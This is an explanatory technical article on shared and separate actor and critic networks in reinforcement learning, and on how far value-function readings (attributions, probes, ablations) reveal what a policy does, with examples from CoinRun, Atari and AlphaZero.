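# Shared and separate actor and critic networks, and what critic readings reveal about the policy

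## What are an actor, a critic and a critic reading?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and sometimes collects a reward. An actor-critic agent learns two functions from this experience. The actor, or policy, turns an observation into a probability for each available action. The critic, or value function, predicts how much future reward the current policy will collect.

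Only the actor chooses actions. The critic helps train the actor, and after training an engineer could discard the critic's output without changing the agent's actions. People still study the critic to understand the agent because it reduces a whole scene to one number, which is easier to interpret than a list of action probabilities. Whether they can learn anything about the actor from that number depends on what the actor and critic share.

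### A game with one reward

CoinRun is a platform video game that comes up often in this literature. In the version used for training in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin at the right-hand end. There is no other reward, and reaching the coin ends the episode.

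Strip this down to an empty corridor. The return from a given step is the sum of all later rewards, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a coin that the agent collects on its next action is worth 10, one action later 9, and one later still 8.1. (Real agents discount far more gently. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used 0.999 per step for their CoinRun agent.)

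The value $V(s)$ of a state is the average return from that state onward if the policy picks every action. Suppose the policy is still poor, and at each step it moves right half the time and stands still otherwise. The value is then about 9.09 one cell from the coin and about 7.44 two cells away. A policy that always moved right would get 10 and 9 from the same cells. The value therefore depends on both the policy and the level.

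The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the policy. When the agent is two cells from the coin, moving right has $Q = 0.9 \times 9.09 = 8.18$ and an advantage of +0.74, while standing still has an advantage of −0.74.

### How the critic enters the policy update

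The actor's parameters, $\theta$, are the adjustable weights of its neural network. Policy gradient methods change them in the direction

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta)\right],$$

where $p_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy $\pi_\theta$ gave to the action it took at step $t$, $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of that action's advantage, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over a batch of recorded steps. Actions that look better than average become more likely, and the others less so.

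Nobody can look up the true advantage, so the algorithm estimates it, and this is where the critic comes in. The basic ingredient is the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's prediction before a step with the reward plus the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and named, adds up these errors over the following steps with shrinking weights:

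$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate depends on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate error counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel out, leaving the rewards received minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate introduces no bias, however inaccurate the critic is, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step.

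In the corridor, suppose the critic wrongly rates the cell next to the coin at 6 instead of 9.09, and the agent, two cells away, moves right twice and collects the coin. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate for the first move is $0.9 \times 6 - 7.44 = -2.04$, so the update makes a good move less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the wrong value no longer affects the estimate, which is +1.56. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the setting Hilton and colleagues used in training, the estimate is +1.38. The critic's errors can therefore reach the actor through the advantage estimate, which is one number per step.

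Most of the agents discussed here use proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates, which is risky, since repeated steps on the same data can carry the policy too far. It therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t = p_t(\theta)/p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})$ between the new and old probability of the action, where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters before the update, and maximizes

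$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further gain once a good action's probability has risen by 20 percent or a bad action's has fallen by 20 percent. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty when the ratio has moved the wrong way. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this objective averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the same method without clipping or any other penalty.

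### Trunks, heads and four designs

A network that turns an image into actions has a trunk and one or more heads. The trunk is the stack of layers that turns the observation into features. A feature is a property of the observation, such as a buzzsaw ahead, that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of its activations. A head is the small final layer that turns features into one output. In the CoinRun network of Hilton and colleagues, five convolutional layers and two dense ones produce 512 numbers, and a last layer of ten units converts those into one value and nine action scores.

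Training uses gradients to change parameters. A loss is a number that measures error, and its gradient with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. A parameter that played no part in producing the output has a gradient of zero, so training on that loss doesn't change it. A programmer can get the same effect with a stop-gradient, which prevents one loss from changing the parameters below a given layer.

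Actor-critic designs differ in which losses train which parameters. With a shared trunk, both heads use the same features and PPO adds the two losses into one. With separate networks, the actor and critic have no parameters in common. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) explains that sharing lets features trained by one objective help the other, but the two objectives can interfere, and both must be trained on the same data with the same amount of reuse. On image-based games, a fully separate policy network has difficulty learning useful features because gradients from the policy objective alone are sparse and noisy.

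Two hybrid methods give the policy network an extra prediction task to get around this. Phasic policy gradient uses value distillation, which trains an auxiliary value head on the policy network to predict values so that the trunk learns value features. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) proposes DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), in which the policy network predicts advantages instead. It also proposes an extension called IDAAC.

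| Design | Policy loss changes | Value loss changes | Extra loss, and what it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk | shared trunk, policy head | shared trunk, value head | none |
| Separate networks | policy network | value network | none |
| Separate networks with value distillation (phasic policy gradient) | policy trunk and head | value network | value prediction: policy trunk, auxiliary value head |
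| Separate networks with advantage prediction (DAAC) | policy trunk and head | value network | advantage prediction: policy trunk, advantage head |

In all four, the critic's predictions also enter the policy loss as plain numbers, inside $\hat A_t$.

An algorithm's name does not determine which row an agent belongs to. PPO works with either arrangement, and in the robot experiments above its inventors shared no parameters between the policy and value function. When the networks are separate, there is no particular reason for their features to match. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that in agents with recurrent memory, the critic's internal representation may diverge from the policy's because the two train on different losses.

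### Procgen

Most of the evidence comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). A program generates each level from a random seed. All 16 games give the agent a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and a choice of 15 actions, and require it to remember very little. CoinRun was the first game, and Hilton and colleagues used an older version of CoinRun, which is why their agent had nine actions. The default network is a convolutional network from IMPALA, an earlier agent.

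Levels are generated so that researchers can train on a fixed set and test on levels the agent has never seen. On the easy setting, they usually train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as common practice. The hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. Agents overfit badly to small training sets, and in the benchmark's own experiments they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

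An agent trained on 200 Procgen levels can learn level-specific information, which identifies a particular training level and may not hold in new ones. Raileanu and Fergus argue that predicting value requires this information but choosing actions does not. If they are right, the actor and critic benefit from different features in Procgen, which makes it useful for studying critics.

### Three ways to read a critic

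A critic reading is anything a researcher infers from the critic. The simplest kind is the critic's output on chosen states. Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's value over 950 CoinRun images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, edited states in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft where the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. They added or removed only the diamond and the pickaxe. In 95.6 percent of the states they tested, the critic's value was highest for the version with both.

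Attribution takes one output and divides the credit for it among the pixels or features that produced it. The crude method is to compute the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel; Langosco and colleagues did this and found the end wall highlighted at least as strongly as the coin. Hilton and colleagues worked on a hidden layer, with a method called integrated gradients. If $A(x)$ is the layer's activation on image $x$ and $F$ the rest of the network up to the value output, the attribution is

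$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha \odot A(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The entries add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they account exactly for the gap between the value of this image and the value the network would give if the layer were silent. Hilton and colleagues describe positive entries as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news". In one frame the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent, and the attribution traced the jump to a yellow-brown curve in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin.

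A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as which level the agent is in, from a network's features (its internal activations) rather than its output. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated the mutual information between features and level identity, which measures how much the features reveal about the level.

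### What a reading might show about the policy

Each of these readings directly describes the critic. Using one to draw a conclusion about the actor requires a further claim, and people tend to confuse three such claims.

The weakest claim, presence, is that the policy network also encodes the information. A shared trunk almost guarantees this, because the policy head has access to whatever the value head reads from the trunk. With separate networks, the critic may encode information that the actor doesn't, so the natural check is to train a probe on the actor's features.

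Saying that the actor uses a feature is a stronger claim. It holds when removing or changing the feature inside the actor changes the actions chosen, and such a feature is called a driving feature. A successful probe cannot establish this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that a network can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The test is an ablation, and ablations have found large gaps between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that separates true from false statements inside a language model and removed some of the features it relied on. Removing features to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped up to 27 percent of its True/False answers. Removing an equally large set that mattered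 only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Tiwari and colleagues trace the idea to the "amnesic probing" of Elazar and colleagues (2021).

Information about value can also be decodable from a model without being used. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models navigate a small grid and trained probes to rank the available moves from the models' hidden states. In 34 to 58 percent of the states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. Conversely, probes can miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that transplanting some activations between images changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations. A weak probe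 result on the actor is therefore poor evidence that the actor doesn't use the information.

The strongest claim, pursuit, is that the policy steers toward the states the critic rates highly. People usually mean this when they read an agent's goals off its value function. Training gives it some plausibility, since moves into states with high predicted value get higher advantage estimates. Naderi and colleagues come close to asserting it. Their Crafter agent ended 69 percent of its episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, and in 72 percent of the states just before, the critic predicted negative future reward. They read this as the agent choosing to stop while it was ahead. But lava ends the episode with a return of zero, and in the other 28 percent the critic predicted zero or more. In those cases the agent walked into lava even though the critic's predictions implied that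 this was no better than the policy's average action. Some of those cases may be accidents.

A cleaner test requires a situation where following the critic and following some other rule would produce different behavior. Langosco and colleagues created one by making the wall at the end of a CoinRun level permeable. Their critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall but had not yet passed it, so an actor pursuing high value should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through.

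## What does a critic reading show when actor and critic share a trunk?

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train the CoinRun agent that walked through the wall. According to their appendix, its actor and critic shared one convolutional trunk. The actor therefore had access to every visual feature the critic had, but it still left the states to which the critic assigned the highest values. Access to those features doesn't mean the actor uses them, and the evidence from shared-trunk agents is mixed on whether it does.

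### One trunk and a weighted sum of losses

Agents that learn from images usually share a trunk between actor and critic, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An early example is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2016. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained A3C agents whose actor and critic separate only at the last step. A greyscale game frame passes through four convolutional layers and then a 256-unit LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries memory from one frame to the next. For a game with $n$ actions, a single final layer turns the LSTM's 256 outputs into $n+1$ numbers. The first $n$ become action probabilities and the last is the value.

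Schulman and colleagues used the A3C paper's network when they ran PPO on Atari games. Since one set of parameters $\theta$ now serves both purposes, PPO needs one objective that covers both:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right].$$

The first term is the clipped policy objective. The second penalizes the critic for missing its target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$, an estimate of the return from that state. The third is an entropy bonus $S$, which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so it discourages the agent from settling on one action too early. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the second and third terms. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) still trains with the same three terms.

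The loss weights matter because both losses contribute gradients to the same trunk. In the corridor example, suppose the critic predicts 6 in the cell next to the coin. The agent moves right, an action with probability one half, and collects 10, so the advantage estimate is 4. On the first update, the gradient of the policy term with respect to the score for "right" is $4 \times (1 - 0.5) = 2$. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the value output has size $2 \times 4 = 8$, which $c_1 = 0.5$ reduces to 4, still larger than the policy gradient of 2. Each gradient passes back through its own head into the trunk, where the two add up.

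Larger rewards can further increase the critic's influence on the trunk. *Beyond Softmax* describes the common step of rescaling advantages within each minibatch. After that step, multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the policy signal unchanged but makes the value signal ten times larger, unless the rewards are also normalized, as Langosco and colleagues did. So a few settings unrelated to the task affect how much of the trunk the critic shapes. With separate networks, $c_1$ no longer controls this trade-off.

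### IMPALA the algorithm and IMPALA the network

The name IMPALA refers to two different things in this literature. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) introduced a training algorithm for running one agent on many machines. Many processes, called actors, play the game with a copy of the policy and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the parameters. (This use of "actor" is unrelated to the actor-critic distinction.) The learner has usually made several updates by the time the experience arrives, so the data come from an older policy $\mu$ rather than the current policy $\pi$ that the learner is improving.

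Espeholt and colleagues correct for the lag with a method called V-trace, which gives the critic an adjusted target at every recorded step. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the target at step $t$ exceeds the critic's current prediction, and let $\delta_t$ be the temporal-difference error, as before. The calculation works backward from the end of a recorded stretch of $n$ steps, where $e$ is zero:

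$$e_t = w_t\,\delta_t + \gamma\, c_t\, e_{t+1}.$$

Each weight is the capped ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. The weight $w_t$ is $\min(\bar w, \pi(a_t|s_t)/\mu(a_t|s_t))$, and $c_t$ is the same ratio with its own cap $\bar c$. (Espeholt and colleagues write $\rho$ for $w$.) If the two policies are identical and the caps are at least 1, every weight equals 1 and the target reduces to the rewards of the next $n$ steps plus the discounted prediction at the end.

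The cap $\bar w$ determines which policy's value function the critic learns. Suppose the old policy chose left and right with probability 0.5 each, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. With a cap of 1, the critic's target policy weights each action by the smaller of its two probabilities, 0.1 for left and 0.5 for right, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The critic converges toward the value of a policy that goes right 83 percent of the time, although the new policy does so 90 percent of the time. The lag between the policies is normally short enough that this difference is small, but an IMPALA critic still estimates the value of a policy somewhere between the one that collected the data and the one the engineer would deploy.

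The rest of the design resembles PPO's. The learner sums policy, value and entropy gradients, each scaled by its own coefficient. Espeholt and colleagues fixed the value coefficient at 0.5 and tuned the entropy coefficient. Their equations give the policy and the value function separate parameter symbols, so V-trace doesn't require sharing. In the smaller of the two networks they tested, however, the policy and value outputs follow the same LSTM.

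The IMPALA network is the larger of those two models. It has 15 convolutional layers, 1.6 million parameters and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Procgen researchers adopted this network and mostly train it with PPO. Langosco and colleagues list their architecture as "Impala" but used neither V-trace nor an LSTM. The label also doesn't specify whether the actor and critic share any layers, because a programmer can build a separate copy of the network for each.

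### Trunks that only the critic trains

In some agents, only the critic's loss trains the layers that the actor and critic share. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) uses this arrangement in soft actor-critic (SAC) for control from pixels. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it keeps learning from stored past experience, and its critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of a particular action in a state. The actor and critic share convolutional weights, and a stop-gradient prevents the actor's loss from changing them. Above those shared layers, the actor and critic each have their own.

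*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) uses the same arrangement and adds a decoder that reconstructs the input image from the critic's features. The reconstruction error also trains the shared layers, so it changes the features the actor receives. *PAMD* (2026) also ties the convolutional weights of actor and critic, and it updates the encoder with the critic's loss plus an extra loss on the features.

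When the actor's loss does not train the shared convolutional layers, every feature in them is there because it helped the critic, helped reconstruct the image, or survived from the random starting weights. The actor gets all its visual information from these features. A critic reading of the convolutional layers is therefore unusually complete, and it is about as certain as possible that the features it finds are available to the actor. But the actor's own layers can ignore most of what they receive. A feature the critic needs to predict how long an episode will last might have no influence on the actor's next movement.

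### How two heads can read different features from the same layer

Why doesn't sharing a layer mean using the same features? Part of the answer is simple linear algebra. Let $h$ be the list of numbers in the last shared layer. The value head computes a weighted sum $V = u \cdot h + b$. The policy head computes one score per action, $z_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a$, also called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

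$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With $n$ actions there are $n-1$ independent differences, and each depends on $h$ through one direction, such as $w_2 - w_1$. The policy therefore depends on at most $n-1$ directions of the last shared layer. Any change in $h$ at right angles to all of them leaves the policy unchanged, however much it changes the value.

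The CoinRun network of Hilton and colleagues has 512 numbers in that layer and nine actions, so its policy head reads at most 8 directions, and its value head reads one. On average, only $8/512$, or about 1.6 percent, of a random value direction's squared length would lie within the policy head's 8 directions. Procgen's 15 actions raise the limit only to 14 directions.

For example, suppose a toy agent can jump or walk, and its last layer holds three features: how near a wall is, how near a coin is, and how many steps are left in the level. The agent's weights are as follows.

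| Output | Wall near | Coin near | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for jumping | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for walking | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 2 | 0 | −3 |

When "wall near" rises from 0 to 1, the probability of jumping rises from 50 to 88 percent and the value rises by 2. When "steps left" rises by 1, the value falls by 3 and the probability of jumping doesn't change. The policy depends only on the wall direction, which accounts for $2^2/(2^2+3^2) = 4/13$, or 31 percent, of the squared length of the value direction. Someone who studied this critic would correctly conclude that the number of remaining steps has the largest weight in its prediction, but would be wrong to expect that number to affect whether the agent jumps. The coin feature affects neither head, although a probe would find it easily.

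Raw scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose both action scores also had a weight of −3 on "steps left". Each score would then change strongly with that feature, but both would change by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities would stay the same.

These figures describe what the design permits, and trained networks may differ greatly from the random case. Both losses shape the shared layer, and information that helps predict reward often helps choose actions too, so training may pull the value direction toward the policy's. Features are also correlated in actual play. If walls always appeared when few steps were left, a jump in value would usually come with a change in behavior even though the two heads read different directions. Hilton and colleagues published their agent's weights, so anyone can compute its actual overlap.

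The limit of $n-1$ directions applies only to the last shared layer. The outputs of earlier layers pass through more nonlinear layers before reaching the heads. A buzzsaw detector in the middle of the network can feed some later units that lower the value and others that raise the score for jumping. Removing the detector would then change both outputs, even if the two heads depend on unrelated directions in the last shared layer. So a critic reading from an early layer is more likely than a reading of the final value direction to identify something the actor uses. Hilton and colleagues worked on an early layer and tested what they found.

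### Removing features that the critic revealed

They started with the attribution method already described, integrated gradients from the value output to a hidden layer. They chose the third of the network's five convolutional layers because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the others. That layer has 32 channels, each a grid that records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. The attribution for one frame therefore assigns credit to each combination of position and channel. In one frame that they picked by hand, the top ten combinations accounted for more than 80 percent of the total.

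To find out which features recurred, the researchers sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and put the attributions into a table, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table using a small number of patterns. Because the method doesn't accept negative numbers, they first separated the positive and negative attributions. Each pattern is a direction in the space of 32 channels, and most lay close to a single channel. They looked at the image patches that activated each direction most and labeled the directions as buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right.

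Up to this point the analysis concerned only the critic. The test was to remove a feature and let the agent play. For a feature with direction $v$, Hilton and colleagues built the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which deletes the component of any activation along $v$ and keeps the rest. They multiplied it into the weights of the next layer. From there on, neither head could receive that feature. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels, and they recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

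| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised failures at buzzsaws from 37 levels to 1,276 and left other kinds of failure roughly unchanged. Removing the other feature raised failures at left-moving enemies about thirtyfold. It also raised failures at right-moving enemies, though far less, which makes some sense because enemies can turn around. Only the actor chooses actions, so its choices must have depended on both features, which Hilton and colleagues found by studying the critic.

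This is the best evidence that a critic reading can reveal something about the policy, but it has clear limits. One is that the edit left much of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws intact. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed at them in 32.20 percent of levels, so the edit produced only about 39 percent of the increase in failures that true blindness did. Repeating the procedure raised that share to about half before other abilities suffered. The policy must also detect buzzsaws in some way that factorizing the critic's attributions didn't reveal. A list of features from the critic can therefore be accurate but omit much of what the actor uses.

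They also didn't remove a comparable feature with little influence on the value. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much the critic contributed to the result. Most of the directions were nearly single channels, so a researcher who removed channels one by one, without looking at the value, might have found the same detectors. The damage was narrow, however, which rules out the possibility that any edit to this layer would have made the agent clumsy.

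The shared feature in this experiment, a buzzsaw detector, is visual. The critic uses it because a buzzsaw ahead makes success less likely, and the policy uses it because the agent has to jump. The edit shows that both depend on the same detector, but it is not evidence that the policy computes how bad a buzzsaw is and acts on the answer. The result would also fit a policy that contains nothing like a valuation, only a learned connection between a round grey shape and the jump button.

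The result also comes from an agent trained on an essentially unlimited supply of levels. Hilton and colleagues trained other agents on fixed sets of levels, and two of the researchers judged how many of the features made sense. Averaged over both judges and two training runs, the share was 20 percent for agents with 100 training levels and 84 percent for agents with 100,000. In the 100-level agent they examined most closely, the features behind the value focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value rose smoothly, as if the network had memorized the time left in each level. They did not run a removal test on that agent. The critic's features are probably a weaker guide to the actor's there, because knowing the time left helps predict reward but is much less useful for choosing a jump.

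Even in the well-trained agent, the value could change without any visible effect on play. Besides the background curve that the network misidentified as a coin, Hilton and colleagues found a frame where the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. The predicted chance of success dropped from 94 to 85 percent for one step and then recovered. That is a large drop for an agent that nearly always succeeds, but they report that neither error affected its behavior. They didn't publish the action probabilities for those frames, so the policy may also have changed briefly.

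### The coin and the wall

The permeable-wall experiment tests whether the actor moves toward what the critic values. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. In the episode they plot in full, the critic's value estimate peaks around step 35, when the agent is just left of the wall, but the agent keeps going.

They interpret this as the critic and actor learning different substitutes for the intended goal, "move to the wall" for the critic and "move right" for the actor. These coincide during training and differ only in the unusual level.

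The low values beyond the wall may be nothing more than the network's output on unfamiliar images, since the agent had never been there and its critic had no training data from that area. If so, the agent's failure to turn back tells us little, because it had no meaningful estimate to disregard. The critic also only predicts reward under the current policy; it doesn't choose actions. On the training levels, moving right when next to the wall was correct because it collected the coin. An actor that had learned this would keep moving right through the wall, whatever value the critic predicted on the other side.

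The objection weakens the claim that the critic has a goal of its own, but it does less to defend the use of critic readings. People read a critic mainly to predict what an agent will do in new situations, and the permeable wall was one. Anyone who had expected the agent to settle where the value was highest would have been wrong 114 times out of 114. No mechanism would have made that prediction come true, because the policy head alone picks the actions. The two heads agree where the training data made them agree, but each extrapolates in its own way elsewhere.

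The two CoinRun studies seem to conflict about the coin. The critic of Hilton and colleagues responded positively to coins, while that of Langosco and colleagues hardly reacted to them. The agents differed in several ways, including the version of the game, the network and the length of training. But the team that built the permeable wall also ran the published network of Hilton and colleagues on levels where the coin had been moved away from the end. That agent also ignored the coin, unless it happened to run into it, and kept moving right. When the team applied the attribution tools to levels of this kind, the coin mostly lost its positive attribution.

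Hilton and colleagues themselves suggested why this might happen. In their levels, coins and long walls both appear at the end. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. A network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and its prediction is the same either way. The attribution accurately shows whichever split the network learned, but not which object would matter if the two appeared separately. A reader who saw the coin light up in green could easily conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin.

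The buzzsaw edit and the wall experiment are consistent. The edit shows that a feature that contributed to the value also affected the actions, while the wall experiment shows only that high values didn't attract the agent. We don't know whether the actor ignored the wall, or whether the two heads used different visual features to recognize the end of the level, because Langosco and colleagues removed nothing from the actor.

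### Separate maps for actor and critic

With a shared trunk, a researcher can also ask which parts of the same image affect each output. Greydanus and colleagues did this for their Atari agents. They blurred one small patch of the frame, ran the network again and measured how much each output had changed. For the critic, the score of a patch is half the squared change in the value. For the actor, it is half the squared change in the action scores, added up over all actions:

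$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(I) - z(I')\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2,$$

where $I$ is the original frame and $I'$ the one with the blurred patch. Repeating this over the whole frame gives two maps, which they drew in blue for the actor and red for the critic.

The study found that, in general, the most important regions for the actor were "very different from those of the critic". In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, good players dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball can score points behind the wall. As training went on, the critic's map came to highlight the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes, while the actor's map highlighted the ball and the paddle. In one game, the critic's map was nearly blank until the agent began to tunnel. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued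 to do so for the next 70 frames.

This division makes sense because an open tunnel means many points soon, which the critic has to predict, while the paddle's next movement depends mostly on where the ball is. In Space Invaders the two maps were more similar. Both often highlighted the area above the player's ship, and when the agent aimed at an alien, the alien appeared first in the actor's map and then in the critic's.

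These maps are consistent with the algebra of the two heads, but they are weak evidence. Greydanus and colleagues describe what they saw in videos of a few episodes and give no number for how much the maps overlap. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behavior that researchers had based on such maps. It lists the claims about aiming in Space Invaders among those that nobody had supported with an experiment.

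The actor's formula is also flawed because it counts every change in the action scores, including changes that raise or lower all of them by the same amount. Softmax cancels these shared changes, as in the toy agent whose scores both depended on the number of steps left. A patch can therefore appear bright blue without affecting the agent's choice. Greydanus and colleagues tried using the action probabilities instead, but kept the scores because they gave sharper maps. Subtracting the average change from all the scores first would have fixed the problem.

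"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" checks its method on a case with a known answer. The agents in this test learned to imitate an expert player. For some of them, a row of hint pixels at the top of the frame encoded the expert's most likely action, while for others the hints were random. The maps clearly distinguished the two groups, which is good evidence that the actor's map can pick up a strong dependence on a small region. The test doesn't cover the comparison between actor and critic, since these agents had learned only to predict the expert's actions.

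### When the policy head picks a win and the value head predicts a loss

A sharper comparison is possible in games simple enough to solve completely. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, uses one network with two heads. For each position the network outputs a probability for every move and a value between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. The program doesn't play straight from the policy head. It first searches ahead through possible continuations, using the move probabilities to decide which to explore and the values to judge where they lead. Training then makes the policy head imitate the result of the search and the value head predict the result of the game:

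$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\mathsf T}\log \boldsymbol{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the game's outcome, $v$ the predicted value, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the move probabilities from the search and $\boldsymbol{p}$ those from the policy head. The last term keeps the weights small. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this loss does not require the two heads to be consistent with each other.

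AlphaZero trained on tic-tac-toe played optimally, but its value predictions were sometimes badly wrong when it was compared with the true outcome of every legal position. In about 4 percent of positions, the squared error of the value was above 3 out of a possible 4, which means that the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. In many positions, the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training.

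For larger games, they looked for value errors by making a trained AlphaZero play the move it rated worst. Over 100,000 games, they collected the endgame positions where the value was badly wrong, finding more than 10,000 in tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board and more than 50,000 in Connect Four. These counts show that bad play easily reaches such positions, but they aren't an error rate for normal games.

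Grupen and colleagues also measured the disagreement. They computed a second policy from the value head alone by evaluating the position after each legal move and applying softmax to the results. They then calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the program's move probabilities and this value-based policy, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 1.41 on the difficult four-by-four positions and 0.975 on those from Connect Four.

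The divergence isn't zero even when the heads agree perfectly. Values lie between −1 and 1, so softmax can make the best move at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the worst. If a position has one winning move and four losing ones, and both heads evaluate it correctly, the value-based policy gives the winning move a probability of only 65 percent. A policy that always plays that move has a divergence of 0.43. If the value head instead rated four moves as winning and one as losing, and the policy always played the losing one, the divergence would be 3.4. Some of the measured disagreement comes from the policy putting more probability on one move than the softmax allows, so individual positions with a winning move and a predicted loss are stronger evidence of disagreement than the averages.

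One comparison by Grupen and colleagues bears on the objection about unfamiliar input. They trained another version of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe from random starting positions, so that it saw every position many times. Its values became almost perfectly accurate, yet the divergence between policy and value was even higher than in ordinary AlphaZero. A more decisive policy probably explains a good part of this divergence, because accurate values and correct moves can't disagree much about which move wins. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the two heads still disagree when the input is familiar.

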